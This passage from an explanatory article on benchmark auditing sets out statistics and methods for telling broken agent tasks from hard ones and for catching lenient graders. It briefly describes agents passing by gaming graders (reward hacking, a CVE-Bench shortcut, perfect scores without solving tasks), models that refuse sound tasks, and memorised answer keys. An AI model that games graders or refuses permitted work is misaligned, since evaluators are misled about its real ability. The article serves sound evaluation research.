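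Zhai and colleagues also found that the models' stated confidence rose by an average of 2 to 11 points on a 100-point scale once the experts had repaired a faulty problem statement. They suggest using low confidence to find ambiguous questions. But these differences are small, and a model can also be unsure of a sound question because it is hard.

FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, also went through a large correction in 2026. In May, an update to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. The new version came out on 12 June. It corrects 135 of the original 350 problems and drops another 12, or 42% in total, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

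These announcements don't explain how the review worked. The AI may have compared models' answers with the key, checked the written solutions line by line, or done both, so the correction can't count as evidence for the consensus signal. The announcements also don't give the share of flags that were confirmed. The final count is about 30 problems higher than the share flagged in May would imply, so either the AI flagged more problems later or people found faults that it had missed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical and reports higher scores on the new version, with similar rankings.

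### When a consensus is wrong, or never forms

Some tricky questions lead most models to the same wrong answer. In one pronoun puzzle that Vendrow and colleagues checked, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the model must say what "it" refers to. The right answer is the coffee, but most of the models they tested chose the pen, which is more often full of ink. They also found three models, two of them from Google's Gemini family, that nearly always named the first event when asked which of two happened second. A panel of those three would reject correct keys on over 85% of such questions. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may not make these mistakes.

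Outdated facts can produce the same pattern. Suppose a question asks for a country's sales tax rate, which changed last year. Models trained before the change all give the old rate, so they are wrong if the key has the new one. But if the key has the old rate, recent models all give the new one and the key is wrong. The models agree with each other in both cases, so the reviewer has to find out when the rate changed and which date the question means.

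If models have memorised a wrong answer key, they will agree with it, so comparing their answers with the key won't reveal the error. One Omni-MATH question asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular mathematics competition in November 2023, which nobody could work out from the question alone. GPT-5 gave the key's answer without seeing the competition's papers, and Ballon and colleagues take this as a sign that the data may have leaked into its training.

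An ambiguous question can also go undetected if the models happen to interpret it as its author did, so Vendrow and colleagues treat their counts of faulty questions as lower bounds.

Using the models' shared answer as a new key would make these problems worse. Kim and colleagues used the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for grading others. Models weaker than the judge got inflated scores because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct, and the inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company. Models stronger than the judge lost credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

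### Comparing agents' work

Agent benchmark tasks often have no short answer to compare, so an auditor has to compare what the agents produced. In the invented task about monthly sales, the stored totals leave out refunded orders, but the instruction never mentions refunds. Suppose five agents each write a program and all five fail. The auditor runs the programs on the same file of orders and groups those with identical output. One program crashes, and the other four print the same totals, which differ from the stored totals in each month by the amount of the refunded orders. A reviewer who rereads the instruction can then see that it doesn't say to exclude refunds.

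This works because the task has one output in a fixed form. An agent that repairs a large codebase or updates a customer's account changes many files or database records, and some, such as timestamps and logs, will differ between any two runs. The auditor has to decide which differences matter, which takes much the same understanding of the task as writing its grader. Correct solutions can also differ wherever the instruction leaves a choice open, so correct runs may never form a matching group.

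Reviewers can also look for independent solutions that fail the same assertion, which is a single check inside a test. The hidden test in OpenAI's scikit-learn example requires a warning that the issue text never mentions. Agents could make the `copy` setting work with very different code, but all of them would fail at the line that checks for the warning, which would show a reviewer where the test is unfair.

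A fair test can produce the same pattern. In the sympy task, several agents might stop `kernS` from crashing but return the wrong fraction, and they would all fail the assertion that compares their result with the correct one. To tell a fair test from a broken one, a reviewer has to check whether the issue text gives an agent enough information to satisfy the assertion. The issue text is sufficient in the sympy task but not in the scikit-learn task.

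Agents are also less independent than they look because they start from the same repository. Even agents built on models from different companies may copy the same nearby code or rely on the same misleading comment. Their failures may differ more than the grader's log shows, because a test usually stops at its first failed assertion. If two solutions fail at the same assertion and someone corrects it, one may pass while the other fails a later assertion.

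## Is a task that no strong agent solves usually broken?

An auditor can flag a task because no run has ever passed it, before comparing any agents' work. Anthropic's rule of thumb from January 2026 is that a task is probably broken if one of the strongest current models fails it in every one of 100 runs. Anthropic supports the rule with examples from its own experience but gives no count. Human reviewers have confirmed defects in 18% to 85% of the unsolved tasks they checked, depending on the benchmark.

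### What a row of failures can prove

If an agent passes a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, it fails n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n straight failures, the 95% upper bound on the pass rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is approximately 3/n, and it comes to 4.6% after 64 failures and 3.0% after 100.

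| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the pass rate | Chance of this result if the true pass rate is 10% | Chance if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 90% |
| 8 | 31% | 43% | 85% |
| 16 | 17% | 19% | 72% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 100 | 3.0% | under 0.01% | 13% |

A sound task that the agent solves on average once in 50 runs will still show 0 passes in 64 runs about 27% of the time. In a benchmark with 100 such tasks, about 27 would look impossible after 64 runs each, and about 13 still would after 100 runs. However many runs fail, the true solve rate could still be above zero, so an auditor can't tell an impossible task from a very hard one by failures alone. Estimating how likely the task is to be broken also requires knowing how common very hard tasks are.

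Evaluators usually have far fewer than 64 runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports that most papers compute scores from a single run per task. In the paper's 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. A single failure on a task is compatible with any pass rate up to 95%.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who write agent tasks, recommends batches of five runs when a strong model fails a task that looks easy. Five failures in five runs rule out only pass rates above 45%, so the purpose of the batch is to supply transcripts to read. The guide suggests checking whether several agents reach the same wrong answer, and whether a small change, such as preinstalling a library or adding a hint, moves the pass rate a lot.

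The strength of the agent matters as much as the number of runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes tests of a coding agent built on a small model, which failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent then solved 7 of those 83 at least once, in 10 of 664 runs. Tasks with low but nonzero pass rates would be expected to produce such a result, so the passes don't show that the modifications helped. Across all the tests, the agent never solved 59% of the 263 tasks it tried. That doesn't show that 59% of the tasks were broken, since a weak agent fails many sound tasks too. The way the runs failed doesn't distinguish broken tasks from hard ones either. In 93% of the unsolved runs, the agent submitted a patch that the tests rejected, which also happens when a strict grader rejects good work.

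### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from OpenAI. After the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

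The reviewers confirmed material defects in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of 138. OpenAI judged these tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. It divided them into three groups:

| Defect | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the issue text never requests | 18.8% | 26 |
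| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. A user asked for pylint's diagram generator to show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The project's fix included a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports by name but the issue never mentions. If an agent adds the feature without creating a function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. An agent might still guess the name, so even this task could have a pass rate slightly above zero.

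The example of wide tests comes from sympy, whose function `nthroot_mod` finds the whole numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. A user reported that the function misses the root 0 in some cases. The pull request that fixed this also closed two other issues. The benchmark took its tests from the whole pull request but its issue text from only this report. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

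The 59.4% covers tasks that o3 did not consistently solve, which could include one it passed in 40 of its 64 runs, so it doesn't measure the precision of a zero-pass flag. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 138 tasks had no passes. The share of broken tasks among those could be higher, because an impossible test produces only failures, or lower, because the hardest sound tasks would also be in that group.

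The audit also has no base rate for defects, because the other 362 tasks received no comparable review. All 500 had passed the same screening in 2024. If the 362 were defective at the same rate, o3's failures would not have helped OpenAI find broken tasks. An equal rate is unlikely for tests that reject correct work, because o3 regularly passed the 362. But a task that a model regularly passes can still be unfair. Its grader may be lenient, or the model may remember the project's fix from its training data. OpenAI suspects this of GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

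The usefulness of a flag with 59% precision depends on the missing base rate. On FrontierMath, where Epoch AI corrected or dropped 42% of the problems, such a flag would do little better than picking problems at random. If only 10% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, it would be very useful.

### Tasks that every model failed

Two other groups started from tasks that none of their models had solved, which is closer to Anthropic's rule. The first studied WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed the same 229 of 684 tasks. The researchers read these tasks and found defects in about 134 (58.5%). They attributed 75 to errors in the instruction or stored answer and 59 to the grader. Some of these graders required an exact match with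 the stored answer although the instruction hadn't told the agent to return only the answer, so they rejected correct answers given in a sentence.

These reviewers were building a replacement for WebArena, which gave them a reason to look hard for faults. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough comparison rate for the same benchmark, though it sampled individual failed runs instead of unsolved tasks. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people independently judged all the runs on which the models disagreed plus a sample of the others. Dong, Ma and colleagues concluded that the grader had wrongly failed 5 of 23 WebArena runs (21.7%). The rate was 15.3% of 150 failed runs across five benchmarks, and 0 of 24 for WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software.

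So defects seem to be more than twice as common among WebArena tasks that three agents failed as among failed runs in general. The comparison is rough because 23 runs is a small sample and the two teams counted different things. If an agent fails a defective task through its own mistake, Dong and colleagues would count the verdict as correct, while the WebChoreArena reviewers would still count the task as defective.

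The second group, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), studied hardware design benchmarks in *RTL-BenchMT*. In these benchmarks, a model writes code for a digital circuit from a description, and a simulation checks the circuit's behaviour. The tasks are single coding problems rather than long agent tasks, but the grading works much as it does in SWE-bench. The team gathered the tasks that all of its models consistently failed. A language-model agent compared a failed design with the reference solution, then checked whether the design followed the description. If it did, the agent looked for a mismatch between the description and the simulation. Engineers verified the defects the agent reported.

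| Benchmark | Tasks | Failed by all models | Confirmed as flawed | Confirmed share of unsolved tasks | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval Machine v1 | 143 | 13 | 11 | 85% | 76.9% |
| VerilogEval Human v1 | 156 | 21 | 14 | 67% | 80.1% |
| RTLLM v1.1 | 50 | 8 | 5 | 63% | 70.0% |
| VerilogEval Human v2 | 156 | 18 | 8 | 44% | 76.3% |
| CVDP cid002 | 94 | 11 | 4 | 36% | 21.3% |
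| CVDP cid003 | 77 | 28 | 5 | 18% | 39.0% |

On the four sets where the best model scored 70% or more, the engineers confirmed that 44% to 85% of the unsolved tasks were flawed. On the two CVDP sets, where the best score was under 40%, they confirmed flaws in 18% and 36%. This would make sense if models fail many sound tasks on a hard benchmark but mostly flawed ones on an easy benchmark. The counts are small, though, and one task changes the RTLLM figure by more than 12 points.

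The cid002 row is also hard to reconcile with the published scores. The six models with published scores on that set have scores that add up to 86%, so they would leave at least about 14% of the tasks unsolved even if no two of them solved the same task. The table lists only 11 of 94, or 11.7%, as unsolved. Passes from additional runs might explain the gap, but the 36% for this set is less trustworthy than the others.

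The models were also old. The strongest was Claude 3.7, and current models would probably solve some of the tasks that all of these models failed. If so, a larger share of the remaining unsolved tasks would be flawed. The confirmed shares are probably also too low because engineers checked only the defects that the agent reported. A task whose flaw the agent missed would have counted as hard.

Repairing the flawed tasks had little effect on scores. Wang, Liu and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of the flawed tasks, which made up between 4% and 10% of each benchmark. If the flaws had been the only cause of failure, scores should have risen by up to that amount. Claude 3.7's scores changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 points, and GPT-4o's by between −1.3 and +3.8. Either the repairs were incomplete, or many of these tasks were flawed and also too hard for the models. Finding a real defect in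 an unsolved task therefore doesn't show that the defect caused the failures. This applies to OpenAI's 82 tasks too, since OpenAI did not report fixing them and rerunning the models.

### A benchmark where most unsolved tasks held up

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from Terminal-Bench 3, which its builders meant to be hard for the best models. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined the record of its production, which covers 639 tasks and more than 21,000 ordinary agent runs. No ordinary run had passed 125 of the tasks. For each of these they asked a fixed series of questions, and stopped at the first one that settled the case:

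1. Does the reference solution fail its own grader? It did on 14 tasks.
2. Did infrastructure problems, such as a crashed machine, cause at least half of the failed runs? They did on 8.
3. Is there firm evidence that an agent can pass by getting round the grader? There was on 4.
4. Did the reference solution pass every time anyone ran it? It did on 78, which Lue Chee Lip and colleagues call certified-unsolved candidates.

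The record was not enough to show that anyone could solve the last 21 tasks. The screen confirmed a defect in 26 of the 125 tasks, or 21%. Even if all 21 uncertain tasks were broken too, the share would be 38%.

Two of the tasks had no passing runs, but in very different circumstances. Agents failed iron-codex in all 33 runs, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and its reference solution passes. All 18 runs of pipeline-tied-weights ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any real work. By the formula, 18 failures would put the pass rate below about 15%, but those runs contain no information about the agent.

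Lue Chee Lip and colleagues note that the 78 certified tasks are not necessarily sound. For 53 of them, the record has only one run of the reference solution. A more important limit is that a reference solution can pass a grader that is too strict. Both of OpenAI's examples would pass this screen. The pylint project's own fix contains `get_annotation` and the sympy project's own fix closes all three issues, so both fixes pass the hidden tests. OpenAI's engineers compared the tests with the requirements in the issue text to look for the defects that the Terminal-Bench screen can't detect. The 21% is therefore a lower limit on the share of broken tasks, and part of the gap between it and OpenAI's 59.4% may come from the different review methods.

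A solution from someone who hasn't seen the grader would be better evidence. One way to get it is to record a person doing the task, as *Instruction Agent* (2025) did for 20 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop computer tasks. The 20 were chosen at random from the 130 that three leading open-source agents had all failed. The demonstrations were meant to guide an agent, but an auditor could send the person's finished work to the grader. If the grader rejects it, the task needs a review.

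Terminal-Bench's records also show that a zero-pass rule would miss some defective tasks. Among the proposed tasks that its reviewers rejected, the average pass rate was 17% for ambiguous tasks and 18% for tasks with broken or erratic setups, so agents sometimes solved some of them. A language model assigned the reasons for rejection from the reviewers' discussions, so these averages are approximate.

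Anthropic's rule probably suits its intended readers, who are teams testing their own products, often beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from failures they have seen. Those tasks aren't chosen to defeat the best models, so it is surprising when a strong model always fails one. Builders of frontier benchmarks select tasks that are unsolved, so constant failure on one of them is much weaker evidence of a defect.

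### Failures that come from the setup

The upper bound assumes independent runs, but as Anthropic points out, runs that fail because of the same environment limit are not independent. If a task needs 8 gigabytes of memory and the machine has 4, a thousand failures are no more informative than one.

One common cause is the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. CORE-Bench asks agents to rerun the code of published scientific papers and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's standard harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, on the same tasks and with the same grader. Opus 4.5 could therefore solve many of the tasks it had failed in the standard harness. The effect depends on the model, since the older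 Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in the standard harness. In the WebArena study, all three agents used the same harness, so their shared failures may partly reflect its limits.

The rest of the CORE-Bench case supports Anthropic's rule. Reviewers found faults in nine tasks. They manually marked Opus 4.5's answers correct on eight and removed the ninth because its paper's dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, leaving only two tasks that the agent had really failed. Some of the grading faults had been there from the start but were hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because weak agents rarely gave the correct but unexpected answers that exposed them.

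Limits on memory and time can also make an agent score zero on a solvable task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs when the benchmark's recommended memory and processor allowance was a hard ceiling, and 0.5% when there was no ceiling. The score was 6 points higher without a ceiling. Most of the runs that crashed under the strictest limit would have failed anyway, and tripling the allowance hardly changed the score. Above triple the allowance, the extra memory let the agent use approaches that were impossible under tighter limits.

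A memory limit can make one model fail every run and not affect another. In a task about fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing many Python packages and run out of memory before writing any code of their own. Others do the math with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. An auditor who ran only a model of the first kind might see every run fail on a solvable task.

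Running a second model can also expose defects that are unclear from one model's failures. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found that the instructions for some of its tasks gave a target score lower than the one the grader required. Anthropic reports that models such as Claude lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated target did better. Flagging only the tasks that every model fails would miss this kind of defect.

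Problems with websites can also cause zeros. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 OSWorld tasks that use the Chrome browser. Those defects are lasting, so a zero on such a task is a correct sign that it is broken. Other website problems may be temporary. In one failed run that Dong and colleagues examined, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a bot check from another. The same agent might have succeeded on a different day, so repeated runs should be spread over several days.

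Terminal-Bench 4.0 tries to remove such causes. Its maintainers ran the tasks with generous resources, chose limits that no longer affected the results, and gave every task the same eight-hour time limit. The strongest models now rarely run out of time. Most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds the maximum output length. The maintainers removed two tasks because of refusals. A model that always refuses a task will have a pass rate of zero, even if the task is sound and the model has the skill to do it.

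## When do passes show that a grader is too lenient?

A grader can wrongly pass a run as well as wrongly fail one, but people seldom check the passes. When a grader rejects good work, the agent's developers lose points, so they have a reason to read the transcript and report the task. Nobody complains when bad work passes and gains them points. Reviewers also tend to focus on failures. Anthropic's advice on transcripts is mostly about whether failures were fair, and OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 did not consistently solve, so its corrections would mostly raise scores.

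Neglected errors from lenient grading can be large. Researchers have obtained perfect scores on whole benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, without solving any of the tasks. Lenient graders do further harm when developers use their verdicts to improve an agent. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that a system that chooses its next version by a flawed grader's verdicts ends up optimising for the flaw, a problem known as reward hacking.

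### Agents that do nothing

The easiest check is to submit an empty run, in which the agent sends no reply and changes nothing, and flag every task it passes. This needs no language model, and one attempt per task is enough unless the grader is inconsistent.

Zhu and colleagues' empty agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, compared with 35% for the GPT-4o agent. All its passes came from requests that an agent should refuse, which also make up 6% of the retail tasks. The grader passes these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that looked up the ticket, read the fare rules and explained the refusal would get the same result as one that never answered. In a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the grader only searches the reply for certain text from the database, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass.

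An empty pass is expected when the right result is to leave the database unchanged, as it is in the τ-bench tasks. Deleting these tasks would be a mistake. Anthropic advises evaluators to test both cases where an agent should act and cases where it shouldn't, because a team that tests only whether its agent searches the web when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. A better fix is to add a check that only a working agent would pass, such as whether it looked up the booking or told the customer why it was refusing.

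The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, still has the problem. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 of its airline and banking tasks and found 24, all in the airline set, where the reference solution doesn't change the database. On 23 of them the grader checks nothing else, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. Similarly, some WebArena questions have no answer, and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply.

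A benchmark can reject every empty run and still have lenient graders. SWE-bench rules out empty passes by design, because each task has at least one test that fails on the unrepaired code. Empty runs also failed on all 72 tasks that Zhang and colleagues could test in two newer benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks. But the grader that checks only January's sales would also reject an empty submission, even though it is lenient.

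### Weaker agents that beat stronger ones

Suppose an evaluator runs a strong agent and a weak one five times each on the same task. If the weak agent passes at least once and the strong one never does, the difference could easily be luck, since two agents that both solve the task 30% of the time would produce this result about 14% of the time. If the weak agent passes at least four times and the strong one never does, luck is a poor explanation, because two agents with the same pass rate would produce that result less than 1% of the time, whatever the rate. A simple rule is to flag the tasks that meet this stricter condition.

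A flag of this kind may mean that the grader rewards something the weak agent does by accident. It can also mean that the grader is too strict, as in the METR tasks where models that followed the stated target scored worse than models that ignored it. According to Anthropic, the grader required agents to exceed the stated score. For example, if the instruction asks for a program with 90% accuracy and the grader accepts only programs above 90%, an agent that stops at 90% fails, while one that ignores the target and keeps improving the program passes.

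In January 2026, METR released a new version of the task suite it uses to measure time horizons. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, about a third of the suite in all (METR, 2026). The usual reasons were a confusing description, a task that agents could easily game, or a scoring error. METR doesn't give a count for each reason or say whether the threshold tasks were among the tasks it removed or changed, so the number of lenient graders is unknown.

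When a weaker agent passes a task that a stronger one fails, the most common explanation other than a lenient grader is probably that the agents are good at different things. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a lower overall score but different strengths could easily pass some of the tasks that GPT-5 always fails.

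A strong agent can also fail because it finds a solution that the task's author didn't foresee. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task about booking a flight after it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer than the expected one. A weaker agent that missed the loophole could have passed.

Evaluators should also be suspicious if every agent passes a group of tasks that ought to be hard. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent has to make the application contact a forbidden outside server. During trial runs, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed this part. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it directly, without attacking the application. After Zhu and colleagues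 closed that route, success rates fell by 10%.

### Passes that took too few steps

If a run passes a long task in only a few steps, the grader may be checking very little. Evaluators often already count the turns, tool calls and tokens in each run, so they can look for short passes without rerunning anything.

A simple rule is to take the logarithm of each passing run's step count on a task and flag any run with a z-score below −3, meaning it is more than three standard deviations below the average of the other passing runs. Logarithms make halving the number of steps count as much as doubling it. The rule leaves out failed runs because an agent that gives up early also produces a short run.

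In an invented example, six runs pass a task in 20, 40, 40, 40, 80 and 5 steps. With base-2 logarithms, one unit is one doubling, so relative to 40 steps the first five runs lie at −1, 0, 0, 0 and +1, and the last lies at −3. The first five have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The z-score of the short run is therefore −3 divided by 0.71, or −4.2, and the rule flags it. Two natural variations of the calculation would miss it:

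| Calculation | z-score of the 5-step run |
|---|---|
| Logarithms, compared with the other five runs | −4.2 |
| Raw step counts, compared with the other five runs | −1.8 |
| Logarithms, with the short run included in the average | −1.8 |

Including the short run in the calculation hides it, because it lowers the average and inflates the standard deviation. With n runs, a z-score calculated that way can't be further from zero than (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.0 for six runs. A threshold of −3 would therefore never flag anything on a task with fewer than 11 passing runs.

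Short passes are often legitimate. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up gradually, and they need to look up less. A new model may therefore look like an outlier on most tasks. If it takes half as many steps as older models everywhere, the evaluator can allow for that and flag only the tasks where the gap is much larger. A model may also finish quickly because it remembers the fix from its training data or looks up the published one during the run. Such a pass is worthless as a measure of skill, even if the grader is sound.

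Steps are a better measure than minutes. METR doesn't report how long agents take because the time varies greatly with the company hosting the model and the agent's setup.

Comparing runs within a task also fails if every agent finds the same shortcut, since all the passes are then equally short. An evaluator could instead compare tasks, and look at any task that takes an expert eight hours but that agents pass in five steps. However, the human times are uncertain. METR's new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured how long people take on only five of them. The rest have estimates, so a task that looks suspiciously easy may have an inflated estimate.

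To find false passes, METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to pick out runs in which the agent may have gamed the grader. Several people check each run before METR changes its score. METR does not mention run length when describing this search.

### Submitting work that is known to be wrong

All these signals depend on an agent happening to do something that exposes the grader. Auditors can instead deliberately submit wrong solutions and check whether the grader accepts them. Zhang and colleagues did this because they were building Veritas, a program that writes graders, and needed reliable verdicts to compare its graders with. They first confirmed that the reference solution passed in their own setup, then submitted altered versions of it or other answers that should fail.

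| Benchmark | Tasks | What they submitted | Tasks with a confirmed defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 106 | Reference patch with one block of changes missing | 36 |
| τ²-bench | 146 | Empty runs, and reference solutions with one step missing or one value changed | 57 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | Solutions written to fit gaps in the grader | 27, including some that reject correct work |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66, of which 33 testable | Damaged output files, and results of reference scripts cut short | 6 |
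| TB-Science | 70, of which 39 testable | The same | 3 |

DeepSWE is a set of long programming tasks whose hand-written checks are meant to accept any working implementation. Zhang and colleagues consider its graders the strongest they examined, but on 36 of the 106 tasks (34%) the graders gave full marks to a reference patch with one hunk (a block of neighbouring changes) removed. They treat every such patch as incomplete, but a few of the 36 may deserve full marks because the missing hunk was unimportant. When they removed single lines instead, patches on 50 tasks still got full marks, and on at least 18 of those tasks the missing line was a comment or documentation.

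The Terminal-Bench result looks small next to DeepSWE's partly because the reference solution worked in Zhang and colleagues' setup on only 33 of the 66 tasks. Six of those 33 tasks, or 18%, were defective. The alterations were crude, such as multiplying the first number in an output file by 1.1, deleting a record, or cutting off the last tenth of the file. The graders accepted 44 of the 133 altered solutions. Fifteen of the 44 had the same effect as the reference solution, for example because the cut had removed only a printed message, and Zhang and colleagues examined the other 29 by hand. In total, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement of the task, and 10 broke a requirement that the tests didn't check. An accepted alteration therefore had a precision of only 23% as a flag for a lenient grader.

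For Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, a language model read the source code of each grader and looked for gaps. One grader compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to an unknown customer. Another is meant to check a survival analysis but accepts a solution that replaces the survival times with random numbers.

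Submitting answers with known errors also helps test graders that are language models. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, has one model grade all 500 tasks and tells it to accept numbers up to 5% off. Zhang and colleagues submitted answers with numbers 6% off, and the grader wrongly passed them on 40 tasks. It also wrongly failed answers with numbers 4% off on 100 tasks. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by Daniel Kang, describes a simpler mistake by WebArena's model grader, which accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the duration of a route that takes 63 minutes.

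Zhang and colleagues conclude that graders are more often too lenient than too strict. They reach this conclusion partly because, on DeepSWE and the two command-line benchmarks, they checked for false passes but not for correct alternative solutions that the graders rejected. Where they checked for both kinds of error, the results were mixed. No τ²-bench grader rejected a correct variant. Of the suspected defects in Agents' Last Exam that remained after a second model's review, 91 were lenient and 29 were strict. On MCP-Atlas, strict errors were more common.

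### Weak tests that look sound

Deliberate damage can miss weak tests if the damage is too crude. Zhang and colleagues also removed one line from the reference patches of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On the 138 tasks with stable verdicts, the tests rejected every damaged patch the researchers could build. Yet UTBoost, a 2025 project by Yu, Zhu, He and Kang that added tests to SWE-bench, found 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%) where the original tests accepted wrong patches. At that rate, about seven of the 138 tasks would have weak tests. A patch with a missing line often doesn't work at all, but an agent's wrong patch may handle the reported case and fail on an unusual one.

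The 26 tasks are a minimum because extra tests catch only the errors they check for. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of the same benchmark, UTBoost found wrong patches passing on 7.7% of tasks. The effect on rankings was larger. Zhu and colleagues say that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were wrong, which is possible because a few tasks can change the order of agents with similar scores.

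Test inputs can be too similar as well as too few. In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics processors, and the grader compares its output with that of a correct version on random inputs. The inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues rechecked a set of published solutions with more varied inputs and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

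The number of false passes also depends on the standard for finished work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of real software issues. Reviewers read a subset of its patches and found none ready to merge. METR concludes that the agent often got the core function right, so the tests may have measured that fairly. They are too lenient if people read the score as the share of issues the agent can finish.

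Making a lenient grader stricter can cause it to reject correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues had language models write new graders for Terminal-Bench tasks from the instruction and the starting files, without showing them the reference solution. Veritas's graders rejected 97% of empty runs but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Anyone who tightens a grader should therefore also test it on several correct solutions that differ from the reference.

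## Which run statistics separate a hard task from a broken one?

An unsolved task is less likely to be broken if the benchmark also has many sound tasks that agents never solve. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are broken, and agents fail every run on 90% of the broken tasks and 5% of the sound ones. Then 90 broken and 45 sound tasks go unsolved, so an unsolved task has a 67% chance (90/135) of being broken. If the benchmark is new and agents instead fail every run on 40% of the sound tasks, 360 sound tasks go unsolved and the chance falls to 20%.

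The calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before any runs, the odds that a task is broken are 1 to 9. A clue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the clue's frequency among broken tasks divided by its frequency among sound ones. On the older benchmark, the ratio for an unsolved task is 90%/5%, or 18, which turns 1 to 9 into 2 to 1. On the new one, it is 90%/40%, or 2.25, which gives 1 to 4. The table shows the probability that an unsolved task is broken for other starting points, again assuming that agents never solve 90% of broken tasks.

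| Share of tasks that are broken | 5% of sound tasks unsolved | 20% unsolved | 40% unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 19% | 11% |
| 10% | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 30% | 89% | 66% | 49% |

The 90% is a high estimate, because some agents do pass ambiguous tasks. If only half of the broken tasks went unsolved, the 67% would fall to 53%, and the other half of the broken tasks would not be flagged.

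*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 84 tasks in the Roblox game editor, with 16 attempts per model and task. The best model passed 51.7% of its attempts, and six tasks had no passing attempt from any model. The reference solutions to all six passed, and Turkel and colleagues found no mismatch between each grader and its prompt. They had already dropped two other tasks with checks that could fail good work. If no model had passed those two either, 2 of 8 unsolved tasks were broken, which is close to the share in the new-benchmark example.

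In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. On 27 items, all the models except a few specialised ones rejected the answer marked correct. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged that 22 had the wrong answer marked and 5 had no single best answer. Most of these items offered only two answers, so a model that guessed would be right half the time, and difficulty alone could hardly make more than 100 models fail. Unanimous failure is much weaker evidence that a programming task is broken, because an agent that guesses at one almost never passes.

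### What each explanation predicts

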